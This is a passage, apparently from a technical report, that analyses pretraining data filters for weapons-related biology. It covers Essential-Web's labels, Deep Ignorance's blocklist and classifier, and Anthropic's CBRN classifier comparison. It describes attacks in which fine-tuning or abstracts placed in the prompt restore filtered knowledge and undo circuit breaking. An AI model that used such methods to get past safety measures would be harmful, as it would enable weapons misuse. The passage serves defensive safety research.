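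The instructions took up 2,104 tokens, more than twice the length of an average document. A student trained for one task doesn't need them, and removing them made labelling a further 1.4 times faster. The software was already caching its work on the instructions, but removing them still helped, presumably because each new token had to be compared with the cached ones. Together, the three changes made labelling about 50 times faster.

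The job would have taken the teacher at least 4.7 million GPU-hours, or more than a year on the same 512 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $9.4 million, compared with about $180,000 for the student. The teacher's actual cost would be higher, because Hojel and colleagues timed it on instructions that covered only eight of the twelve labels.

Essential-Web's student model writes out its labels. A classification head, a small output layer that scores every label at once, would have made it a further 2.7 times faster. By the 2P rule, a 0.5-billion-parameter network reading 24 trillion tokens needs 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs, which an MI300X at 40% of its peak would deliver in about 13,000 hours. With a classification head, the run would take 2.7 times as long as this estimate, close to the ratio for FineWeb-Edu's encoder. The real run took seven times as long as the estimate. A developer budgeting for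 a scorer that only reads might therefore multiply the FLOP-based estimate by about three, and allow much more for one that writes out its answers.

Labelling the sample with the teacher also took a lot of compute. At 1.4 documents per second, 104.6 million documents take about 21,000 GPU-hours, and Hojel and colleagues ran a second pass to add the remaining labels. They later found that training the student on 12 billion tokens gave about the same agreement as training on 82 billion. The smaller set is roughly 12 million documents, which the teacher could label in about 2,400 GPU-hours per pass.

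For documents over 30,000 characters, the student model was given only the beginning, a random part of the middle and the end, about 10,000 characters each. This hardly matters for deciding whether a book is about chemistry, but a harm filter that sampled documents the same way would miss a dangerous passage that fell between the samples.

### How accurate the labels are

Hojel and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with two reference annotators, using a variant of Cohen's kappa:

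κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P₀ is the share of documents on which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two annotators count as agreeing if they share at least one label. On 2,017 random documents, the teacher averaged 0.74 and the student 0.71. On 871 documents weighted towards science and technology, they averaged 0.74 and 0.73. Large changes in both directions partly cancel out in these averages, as the results for random documents show.

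| Label | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, broadest level | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Subject, most detailed level | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Education level | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Extraction artifacts | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The worst result is for extraction artifacts, such as leftover menus and broken formulas. Raw agreement fell less than kappa, from 93% to 79%. Kappa counts only agreement beyond chance, and because most pages have no such damage, annotators who labelled at random would still agree on more than 70% of them. The drop is still serious, since the share of documents with a disagreement tripled from 7% to 21%. Kappa can also fall while raw agreement rises, as it did for education level, where raw agreement rose from 96% to 98%.

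The shortcuts that made the student fast seem to have caused part of the collapse. In an earlier test with eight labels, Hojel and colleagues trained one student with the full instructions and long answers and another with neither. The two students' average scores were almost the same, but on extraction artifacts the first scored 0.31 on random documents and 0.48 on scientific ones, while the second scored 0.20 and 0.21. A developer who needs one particular label would benefit from checking its score, because the average can stay level while that score falls sharply.

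The reference annotators are models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. To justify this, Hojel and colleagues had six people label 1,150 documents for four of the categories. Kappa was 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of people, and 0.48 to 0.74 between people and strong language models. Every one of the six agreed more with the models than with the other people. This suggests that the models are at least as consistent as hurried human labellers, but it doesn't show that their labels are correct. Claude and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with each other at 0.81, but models that learned from similar text may well share mistakes, which kappa would not detect.

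A test that depended less on other models used 30 code websites and 42 mathematics websites that people had checked by hand. Recall here is the share of those sites' pages that a filter retrieves. Hojel and colleagues also trained two fastText classifiers for comparison.

| Target | Filter | Recall | Share of all documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Student's labels for subject and page type | 95.8% | 4.9% |
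| Code | fastText | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| Mathematics | Student's subject label | 97.6% | 0.5% |
| Mathematics | fastText, threshold 0.5 | 74.6% | 3.8% |
| Mathematics | fastText, threshold 0.1 | 98.5% | 47.9% |

Mathematics makes up about 0.5% of the crawl, according to the subject labels. The fastText filter had to keep nearly half of all documents to match the student's recall, so at most about 1% of what it kept was mathematics.

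Hojel and colleagues acknowledge, though, that these were simple baselines. The code classifier's positive examples were documentation for software packages, while many of the test sites are question-and-answer forums, so its 25% recall may be due more to the examples than to the method. The test is also somewhat easy for every filter, because pages on well-known mathematics sites are easier to recognise than a proof on a travel blog. Recall on pages scattered across other sites is probably lower than 98%.

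### Spreading the cost over many filters

90,000 GPU-hours is a lot for a single filter. A scorer running at FineWeb-Edu's rate would read 24 trillion tokens in about 9,600. If the two kinds of chip count as equal, the twelve labels use less compute than separate scorers only after nine or ten filters, or after about four with a classification head. But the labels are public, so everyone's filters count toward that number. A developer who wants a chemistry corpus can write a query in a few minutes and run it without a GPU.

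Hojel and colleagues built collections for mathematics, code, medicine and science in this way and tested them by annealing 2.3-billion-parameter models on each. The model annealed on their mathematics pages solved 21% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A model annealed on the best purpose-built collection of web pages solved 26%, and one annealed on an older purpose-built collection solved 15%. In medicine and science, their best collections, which combined the labels with an existing quality score, beat the alternatives they tested.

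Stored labels can also reduce the number of documents that another classifier has to process. FineMath, the best of the purpose-built mathematics collections, used a 118-million-parameter classifier on 7.1 billion documents. Hojel and colleagues ran the same classifier on only the 116 million documents that their labels marked as mathematics, about one sixtieth as many. A developer filtering for dangerous biology could use the subject labels in the same way.

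Stored labels cover only the categories chosen in advance. Essential-Web has a label for pornographic pages but none for weapons, and adding a category would require another pass over the text. Hojel and colleagues note that storing embeddings would avoid this. FineWeb-Edu's scorer is a frozen encoder with a small regression on top, so a developer who kept its embeddings could add a new score by fitting another regression. Storing a 768-number embedding for each of 23.6 billion documents, at two bytes per number, would take about 36 terabytes, less than half the space of the text.

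### When throwing text away stops paying

All these filters discard most of the text, and their developers tested them on models trained with too little compute to use all of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested filtering with plentiful compute and scarce text. They drew a random 670 million tokens from a pool of 240 trillion and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. One filter kept only English, two removed repetitive pages and pages without common English words, and the other two reproduced the RefinedWeb and DataComp-LM pipelines. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped.

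The smallest model never did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions, once training had run long enough. These results are based on average loss across three collections of fairly clean English, including FineWeb-Edu, so training on unfiltered text gave lower loss even on the kind of page that filters try to select. Adding documents with their words in random order also eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because words from the same subject still appeared together.

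This is not yet a reason to stop filtering. Larger samples of unfiltered text needed more passes to beat filtered text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it took about one pass for 670 million tokens and ten for 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text would overtake text filtered with RefinedWeb's method at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. That is a long extrapolation from experiments on at most 10 billion tokens, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models or later stages of training. However, Wang and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern at ordinary scale. FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, after 8 billion tokens of training, but by 380 billion tokens FineWeb was ahead on that and two other benchmarks.

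The result affects how much false positives matter for a harm filter. A developer with only enough compute to train on a tenth of the available text loses little when the filter deletes a harmless page, because another page takes its place. Once the developer is repeating text for lack of more, there is no new page to replace it, and the model loses whatever it would have learned from the deleted one. The experiments suggest that a large model learns something even from poor pages. How much a narrow filter would lose this way is unclear, since Mohri and colleagues' filters removed at least half of the text and a harm filter might remove 1%.

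They also give a simple model of when filtering helps. Suppose a large model answers a question by weighing up the relevant text it has read, and a share p of that text supports the right answer. Let r be the fraction of the wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of the right text that it keeps. The improvement from filtering is then

−log(p + (1 − p) × r)

This is positive only if r is below 1, so the filter has to remove wrong text at a higher rate than right text. Filtering can help only a little when p is already high. At p = 0.95, a perfect filter improves the result by 0.05, and one with r = 2 worsens it by about as much. Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web pages against exam questions in four subjects. In each subject, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least twelve to one.

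Neither the experiments nor the formula covers filters for dangerous knowledge, which have a different aim. A working protocol for growing a pathogen is harmful because it is correct. In the formula, such a page counts as right text, and removing it makes the model worse, which is what the developer wants on that subject. Average loss and general benchmark scores would barely change if the model learned the protocol. If large models can extract useful information from disordered and low-quality text, they may also learn more from the few dangerous pages that a filter misses. A larger model may therefore need a filter with higher recall, even though false alarms are also more damaging to it.

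## A keyword list followed by a classifier: the Deep Ignorance pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a blocklist of words and a classifier to filter out text about biology related to weapons. They checked every document against the blocklist, then ran the classifier, an encoder, only on the documents it flagged. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text to test the filter's effect.

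Collecting text about real weapons would be risky, so Deep Ignorance used WMDP as a stand-in. WMDP is a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. WMDP also comes with 24,453 papers on the target subjects, including those that experts used to write the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology.

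### Building the word list

O'Brien and colleagues set aside some of the target papers for testing and gave the other 15,231 to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They asked it to list the technical terms in each paper that rarely appear in ordinary text, leaving out words like "pandemic" and "lockdown" that COVID-19 had made common. The model then judged whether each term, taken alone, related to biological risk.

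They then removed terms that were too common in the rest of biology, keeping only the 6,178 terms for which the target papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences. They chose the 40% cutoff by trying several values on a separate set of documents.

The 40% cutoff is fairly loose. The target papers make up about a quarter of the biology papers, so a term spread evenly across all the biology papers would score about 25%. A random sample of the list includes "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also "bioinformatics", "firefly luciferase" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

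The blocklist flags documents that contain at least two of its terms, so a page that mentions only one in passing is not flagged. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, which were all web pages, and 9.36% of the 89 million annealing documents, which were a mixture of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, programming questions and instructions with answers.

### Training the classifier

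The second stage is ModernBERT-large, the 395-million-parameter encoder, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents.

| Source of training documents | On the target topic | Not on the target topic |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

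A classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same knowledge in a lecture or a news story. A language model therefore rewrote each target paper as an article, a lecture transcript and an exam. The classifier also trained on web pages that Llama had labelled. The blocklist had flagged all of these pages, so they were the kind of text the classifier would later process.

The filter splits documents that are too long for ModernBERT into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Unlike Essential-Web's labeller, which processed only samples of a long document, this classifier processes the full text. But longer documents are more likely to be removed by mistake, because they have more chunks that could be wrongly flagged. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the filter would remove about 18% of harmless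 books with 20 chunks.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they set the threshold at 0.0105. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the filter would remove every document with more than a 1 in 95 chance of being on the target topic. It removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, just over half of those the blocklist had passed to it. Anthropic also tuned the threshold in its filtering experiments to balance safety against usefulness.

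### How two stages share the work

The cost and errors of a two-stage pipeline follow from those of its stages. Let c₁ and c₂ be the cost per token of the first and second stages, and e the share of tokens that the first stage passes on. Let r₁ and f₁ be the recall and false-positive rate of the first stage, and r₂ and f₂ those of the second, measured only on documents that reach it. Then

cost per token = c₁ + e × c₂

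recall = r₁ × r₂

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Suppose the first stage flags 98% of target documents and 8% of harmless ones, and the second stage also flags 95% of those target documents and 10% of those harmless ones. The pipeline then removes 93% of target documents and 0.8% of harmless ones. Adding a stage can't raise recall, but it can lower the false-positive rate by a much larger proportion than it lowers recall. A developer can drop the second stage to remove more text, or add a third to remove less.

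The value of e is higher than the share of documents flagged. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running the classifier took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, that is about 97 billion tokens, or 18% of the 550 billion in the two datasets, although the blocklist flagged only about 9% of the documents. The flagged documents must have been about twice as long as the average. C4's blocklist had the same bias toward longer documents.

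### What the pipeline cost

The table shows O'Brien and colleagues' compute estimates for applying both stages to all the text. Training one model took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs.

| Job | FLOPs | Share of filtering total | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling web pages with Llama | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% | 0.14% |
| Writing synthetic training documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% | 0.42% |
| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% | 0.02% |
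| Classifying flagged pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% | 0.22% |
| Classifying flagged annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 100% | 0.83% |

Preparing the classifier's training data took over two thirds of the filtering compute, and running the classifier took less than a third. The largest entry in the compute table, for generating synthetic documents, may be too high. The table lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the generator, but the method description lists an 8-billion-parameter one. If the smaller model wrote the documents, that entry would fall to about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and the total to about 0.46% of training compute. The original total would be 1.2% if training compute were calculated at the usual 6N FLOPs per token instead of the 8.32N that these training runs used.

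Processing the 97 billion flagged tokens once with Llama 3.3 70B as the second stage would have taken about 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs. That is 43% of the training compute, compared with the 0.25% that ModernBERT used.

Without the blocklist, ModernBERT would have had to process all 550 billion tokens, which would have taken 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. With the same preparation, the total would have been only about 2% of training compute, instead of 0.83%. The blocklist therefore saved just over 1% of training compute, but it also meant that the classifier never processed the documents the blocklist had missed.

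### Why 0.83% of the FLOPs took 18% of the GPU-hours

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering took 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, and that training one model took 15,632 GPU-hours. They don't compare the two figures, but by this calculation filtering used about 18% as much compute as training. At $2 per GPU-hour, filtering would cost about $5,800 and training about $31,000.

The training runs averaged 558 trillion FLOPs per second on each GPU. At that speed, the classifier's share of the FLOPs would have taken 38 GPU-hours, but the filtering run took 75 times as long. At 40% utilisation, the factor would still be more than 50, compared with 2.6 for FineWeb-Edu's encoder.

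There are several possible explanations, and the published figures can't separate them:

- The run may have included other work. O'Brien and colleagues call it "end-to-end", which could cover the string matching, with the GPUs reserved but idle. At the speeds of the web filters timed by Gowtham and colleagues, however, simple rules for this much text should need only a few hundred CPU-hours, so the matching would have to have been slow or run on few processors. The run might also have included labelling and rewriting documents with Llama.
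- The classifier may have used a slow number format. They trained it in 32-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's standard peak is about 67 trillion FLOPs per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. If they also ran it that way, the same work would have taken at least 320 GPU-hours.
- The GPUs may have spent much of their time waiting for documents to be loaded, split and tokenized, or processing padding, which the FLOP estimate may not count.

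The classifier itself doesn't need to be this slow. At the speed Warner and colleagues measured for ModernBERT-large, one consumer graphics card would process 97 billion tokens in about 510 hours. At the rate of FineWeb-Edu's scoring run, adjusted for the larger encoder, the job would take about 140 H100 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the training time.

The GPU-hours a blocklist saves depend on how fast the classifier runs. If the classifier accounted for all 2,880 hours and its running time grew in proportion to the tokens it read, classifying the whole corpus would have taken about 16,000 GPU-hours, more than training the model took. At FineWeb-Edu's adjusted rate, it would have taken about 800. Timing the classifier on a small sample would therefore help a developer decide whether to keep a blocklist.

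For a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same pipeline would take about 0.025% of training compute. If filtering ran no faster than it did in Deep Ignorance, it would take about 79,000 GPU-hours, or just over 1% of the GPU time needed for training.

### How accurate the filter is

O'Brien and colleagues report error rates for the blocklist but not for the classifier. On the test set, the blocklist had 98% recall and a precision of 58% or 44%, depending on whether web pages are included. The researchers didn't measure either stage on the actual corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been difficult.

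Other figures in the paper allow an estimate of the blocklist's precision on web pages. Llama labeled 8,538 of the roughly 75,000 flagged pages, or 11%, as on target. Another version of the pipeline, with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, removed 0.94% of all pretraining documents, which is also 11% of the 8.42% that the blocklist flagged. The two estimates are not independent, because the classifier was trained on Llama's labels. But if either is roughly right, about eight of every nine web pages that the blocklist flags are false positives. The true precision may be lower, because Llama was instructed to count borderline documents as on target and to lean toward doing the same for technical text about COVID-19.

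The 98% recall is harder to apply to the web, because it was measured on papers much like the ones that supplied the blocklist's terms, and on rewrites of those papers. Adding web pages to the test raised it from 98.0% to 98.2%, but only because the blocklist had already flagged all of those pages and so could not miss any. Nobody labelled a sample of the 375 million pretraining documents that the blocklist let through. If one in 1,000 of those were on target, the blocklist would have missed 375,000 documents. Its recall would then be about 91%, counting as caught the 3.9 million documents that the classifier flagged at a threshold of 0.5. If one in 200 were on target, recall would be about 67%.

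O'Brien and colleagues argue that the filter's recall is high enough because the filtered models scored close to chance on some versions of WMDP-Bio. These scores are good evidence of high recall for the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests, but the questions and the blocklist come from the same collection of papers. The filter could therefore do well on this benchmark and still miss related knowledge that those papers don't cover.

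The classifier also produces many false positives at the low threshold. If we treat the documents it flagged at 0.5 as the true targets, only about 41% of the annealing documents removed at 0.0105 were on target. O'Brien and colleagues published twelve removed documents, two chosen at random from each of six sources. One describes a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, another reports on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a third is a question about how to protect software from reverse engineering. Even the ones closer to the target are ordinary medicine, such as a study of patients with hepatitis B. This sample overrepresents small sources, since most removed documents were scientific papers and web pages, but O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate is probably high.

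### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing data. They compared four filtering methods against an unfiltered baseline and scored each model on two versions of WMDP-Bio.

The first version consists of 868 multiple-choice questions. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. Deep Ignorance therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The second version, called cloze, has 1,076 questions. The model is given only the question, and the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation counts as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions.

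The general average covers MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
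| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters reduced the cloze score to about chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. That remaining lead may come from knowledge of some of the answers or from clues in the options that the screening missed.

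O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, but the filtered model still scored about ten points lower, so unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

The filtered models' gains in general ability are less convincing. The best general average is 1.8 points above the unfiltered model's, but almost all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, where the filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model 47%. In the experiment with extra multiple-choice training, the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score started at 52% and finished at 62%, so the score seems to depend heavily on details of training or testing. It is safer to conclude that filtering did little general harm than that it helped.

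### Why removing more and removing less gave similar results

The blocklist alone removed about nine times as many pretraining documents as the two-stage filter did at a threshold of 0.5. The two-stage filter in the table used the lower threshold, which removed more documents but still far fewer than the blocklist alone. Despite this difference, the WMDP-Bio scores of the four filtered models are within three points of each other. With 868 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the table can't show which filter works best.

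The results are similar partly because both filters begin with the same blocklist. Anything it misses stays in the corpus either way, and the classifier only restores documents that the blocklist flagged. At a threshold of 0.0105, the restored documents are those the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. If those scores were mostly right, the restored documents would teach the model little about the target topic. The cloze test also can't show any benefit from stricter filtering once a model is guessing.

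Losing harmless text did little damage partly because other text replaced it. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents twice. When they filtered the annealing data with the classifier, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same.

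Most general benchmarks also contain little of what the blocklist removes. If a filter lowered scores by ten points in each of the four MMLU subjects that O'Brien and colleagues count as closest to the filtered material, the average over all 57 subjects would fall by only 0.7 points. Still, the two models with blocklist-only annealing have the lowest MMLU scores in the table, which is weak evidence that using the blocklist alone harms general performance. Scientific text is a large part of the annealing data, so it contains more useful documents that the blocklist alone would remove and the classifier would keep.

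In EleutherAI's summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues write that these results led them to think removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That is reasonable for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens, when much more web text was available. Mohri and colleagues' experiments suggest that it may not hold for a larger model whose developer is already repeating text in training.

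A more informative comparison would use the model trained with the threshold at 0.5, where filtering removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. O'Brien and colleagues released that model but did not report benchmark scores for it in the paper. If it also scored near chance on the cloze questions, a developer could get the same protection while deleting far less harmless text.

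### Trying to teach the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model can add the missing knowledge by training it further (fine-tuning). O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their models on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. The filtered models improved on WMDP-Bio but still scored below the unfiltered model.

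Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when the target topic comes up. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze ones. But a small amount of fine-tuning on the papers brought the circuit-broken model back to about the unfiltered model's score. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it didn't affect the filtered models' scores, because unrelated training can't uncover facts a model never learned.

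O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false versions of the WMDP papers to the annealing data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and on several tests it raised the model's score. They suspect that even false biology text made the model better at guessing the answers.

The papers are an unusually strong training set for this attack, because they include the sources of the exam questions. In the version of the study published at ICLR 2026, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with 80,000 of the annealing documents that the classifier had scored highest and the filter had removed. For the same number of tokens, these documents restored less of the lost knowledge than the papers did, especially on the cloze questions. But they were only about 2% of the annealing documents that the filter removed, and O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker with all of the removed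 text to do better.

The protection therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker to find the right text. An attacker who can run 10,000 steps of fine-tuning can probably run more, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant to fine-tuning rather than immune. They suggest that good data may be harder to get than compute, since WMDP's papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. They expect this durability only for precise knowledge, because they did not find it for harmful behaviour when they tested SafeLM, a model trained on text filtered for toxicity.

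These experiments can't show whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from the general biology that remains in the corpus. Even the unfiltered model scored 53% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model of similar size.

### When the knowledge is in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

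An abstract that contains the answer is easier to use than the results of a real web search, which can be irrelevant or contradictory. A person who can find the right page could also read it without the model's help. But many current systems search the web for their users, and a filtered model in such a system can explain or apply what the search finds.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at answering questions from the abstracts. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts got past every combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

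The same limitation could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could train the model without the sensitive knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model search the database only for users the company trusts, such as vaccine researchers. The developer of an open model has no such control, because whoever downloads the model decides what goes into the prompt.

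## Six ways of detecting weapons-related text: Anthropic's comparison

Deep Ignorance used one kind of classifier, so we can't tell from its results whether a different kind would have made a better filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared six methods of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a broader target than the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered in Deep Ignorance. They ranked the methods on a synthetic test and then trained models on filtered text. The classifier that scored highest on the test made the filter useless when they added it as a second step.

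### How the methods work

| Method | What reads the document | Relative cost | F1 on the synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of named entities | String match | Lowest | Not measured |
| fastText | Table of word weights | Orders of magnitude below the small model | 0.94 or lower |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Small language model | Low enough to score the whole corpus | 0.94 |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Too high for the whole corpus | 0.96 |
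| Loss gap, fine-tuned version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | High | 0.94 or lower |
| Loss gap, prompted version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | High | 0.94 or lower |

For the string match, Chen and colleagues listed names that call for extra caution in this field and scored each document by how densely those names occurred in it. C4 removed a page for one match and Deep Ignorance flagged a document for two, so both rules were most likely to catch long documents. Density corrects for length, but a few pages of dangerous instructions inside a long harmless book would barely raise its score. The fastText classifier learned its weights for words and pairs of adjacent words from text labelled harmful or harmless.

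The fine-tuned and prompted classifiers both start from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of rules that allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic developed the method to guard its chatbots. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff first sort uses of the model into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that may be permissible but relate to the threat. They then generate synthetic prompts and responses for each category and fine-tune a language model on them.

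For the pretraining filter, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, itself one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. For the prompted classifier, which needed no training, they gave the constitution's rules to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, and asked it to flag any text that broke them. They also tried a second constitution that focused on a different aspect of these weapons.

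The loss-gap method, which they call holdout loss, needs no written rules. It compares how well two language models predict the same document. One is an ordinary base model, and the other, the "canary", specialises in harmful text. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so the gap for a document is

gap = average loss of base model − average loss of canary

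Suppose the base model typically assigns each token of a weapons manual a probability of 1 in 20, and the canary assigns it 1 in 10. The gap between their losses is then log 20 − log 10, or about 0.69 per token. On a cake recipe, both models might assign 1 in 8, for a gap of zero. The canary's loss alone would be a poor score, because the canary also predicts simple harmless text well. Subtracting it from the base model's loss cancels out how easy the text is to predict in general.

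Chen and colleagues built one version of the canary by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents, and another by putting harmful documents in the prompt of a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. Either way, the score can reflect style as well as subject, so a harmless paper written like the canary's examples may also score high. The method also runs two models over each document, which probably makes it the most expensive of the six.

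Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but its prices give some idea of the cost of classifying text with them. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list price of $3 per million input tokens, reading 15 trillion tokens once would cost $45 million, although Anthropic pays less to run its own model. A small classifier would cost far less. Scoring the corpus with a 1-billion-parameter classifier would add about 0.3% to the compute for training a model with 100 billion active parameters on the same text, and an 8-billion-parameter classifier would add 2.7%.

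### The synthetic test

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a helpful-only version of the same model produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The researchers left the named-entity list out of the test because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

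Classifying the documents in this test is much easier than classifying a web crawl. Every document is an answer to an exam question, written by one model, and stays on its subject. Web pages include scanned papers, forum arguments and news reports that mention a relevant fact in passing. The prompted classifier also judged text written by versions of the model it runs on, which may have helped its score.

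F1 would be a weak guide even if the documents were real. On a test set that is half harmful, a classifier that catches every harmful document but wrongly flags 13% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.94. So does one that catches 89% of harmful documents and flags no harmless ones. In a corpus of 15 billion documents, the first would flag almost 2 billion harmless documents and the second none. Chen and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, or what share of the test documents were harmful.

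### Why the top scorer ruined the filter

Anthropic scored the whole corpus with the fine-tuned classifier and compared three filters: that classifier alone, that classifier with the prompted classifier as a second step, and that classifier with the named-entity list in parallel. To measure the effect of filtering, Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Both models in a pair saw the same number of documents, because the filtered set came from a larger pool.

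Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone lowered the model's WMDP score. With the prompted classifier as a second step, the filtered model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one.

A second step should weaken the filter somewhat, because it can clear documents that the first step flagged but cannot flag more. But if the prompted classifier had confirmed 95% of the harmful documents that reached it, the filter should have kept nearly all of its effect. Either the classifier cleared most of the documents from which the model was learning the answers, or random variation between training runs hid the remaining effect.

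Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones for the test to predict performance on the corpus. That must be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the fine-tuned classifier did better, since its training examples were presumably synthetic too. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples.

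Another possibility, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the benchmark is at fault rather than the classifier. WMDP is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and much of the text that helps a model answer its questions may be ordinary virology or toxicology. A classifier that applied the written rules correctly would leave that text in, so the WMDP score would stay high even if the filter had removed everything its developer considered dangerous.

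Reading a sample of the documents on which the two classifiers disagreed would help decide between these explanations. Chen and colleagues read some flagged documents and found that these matched the target, but don't say how many they read or whether they looked at any that the prompted classifier had cleared.

A lead of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic text is little reason to choose one filter over another. Training a model on the filtered text is a better test, but expensive. Developers of quality filters can compare candidates with short training runs, like the 110 GPU-hour tests used for Ultra-FineWeb. Testing whether a filter removes dangerous knowledge requires a model capable enough to learn some of it from the unfiltered text, because a model that is guessing scores 25% with any filter.

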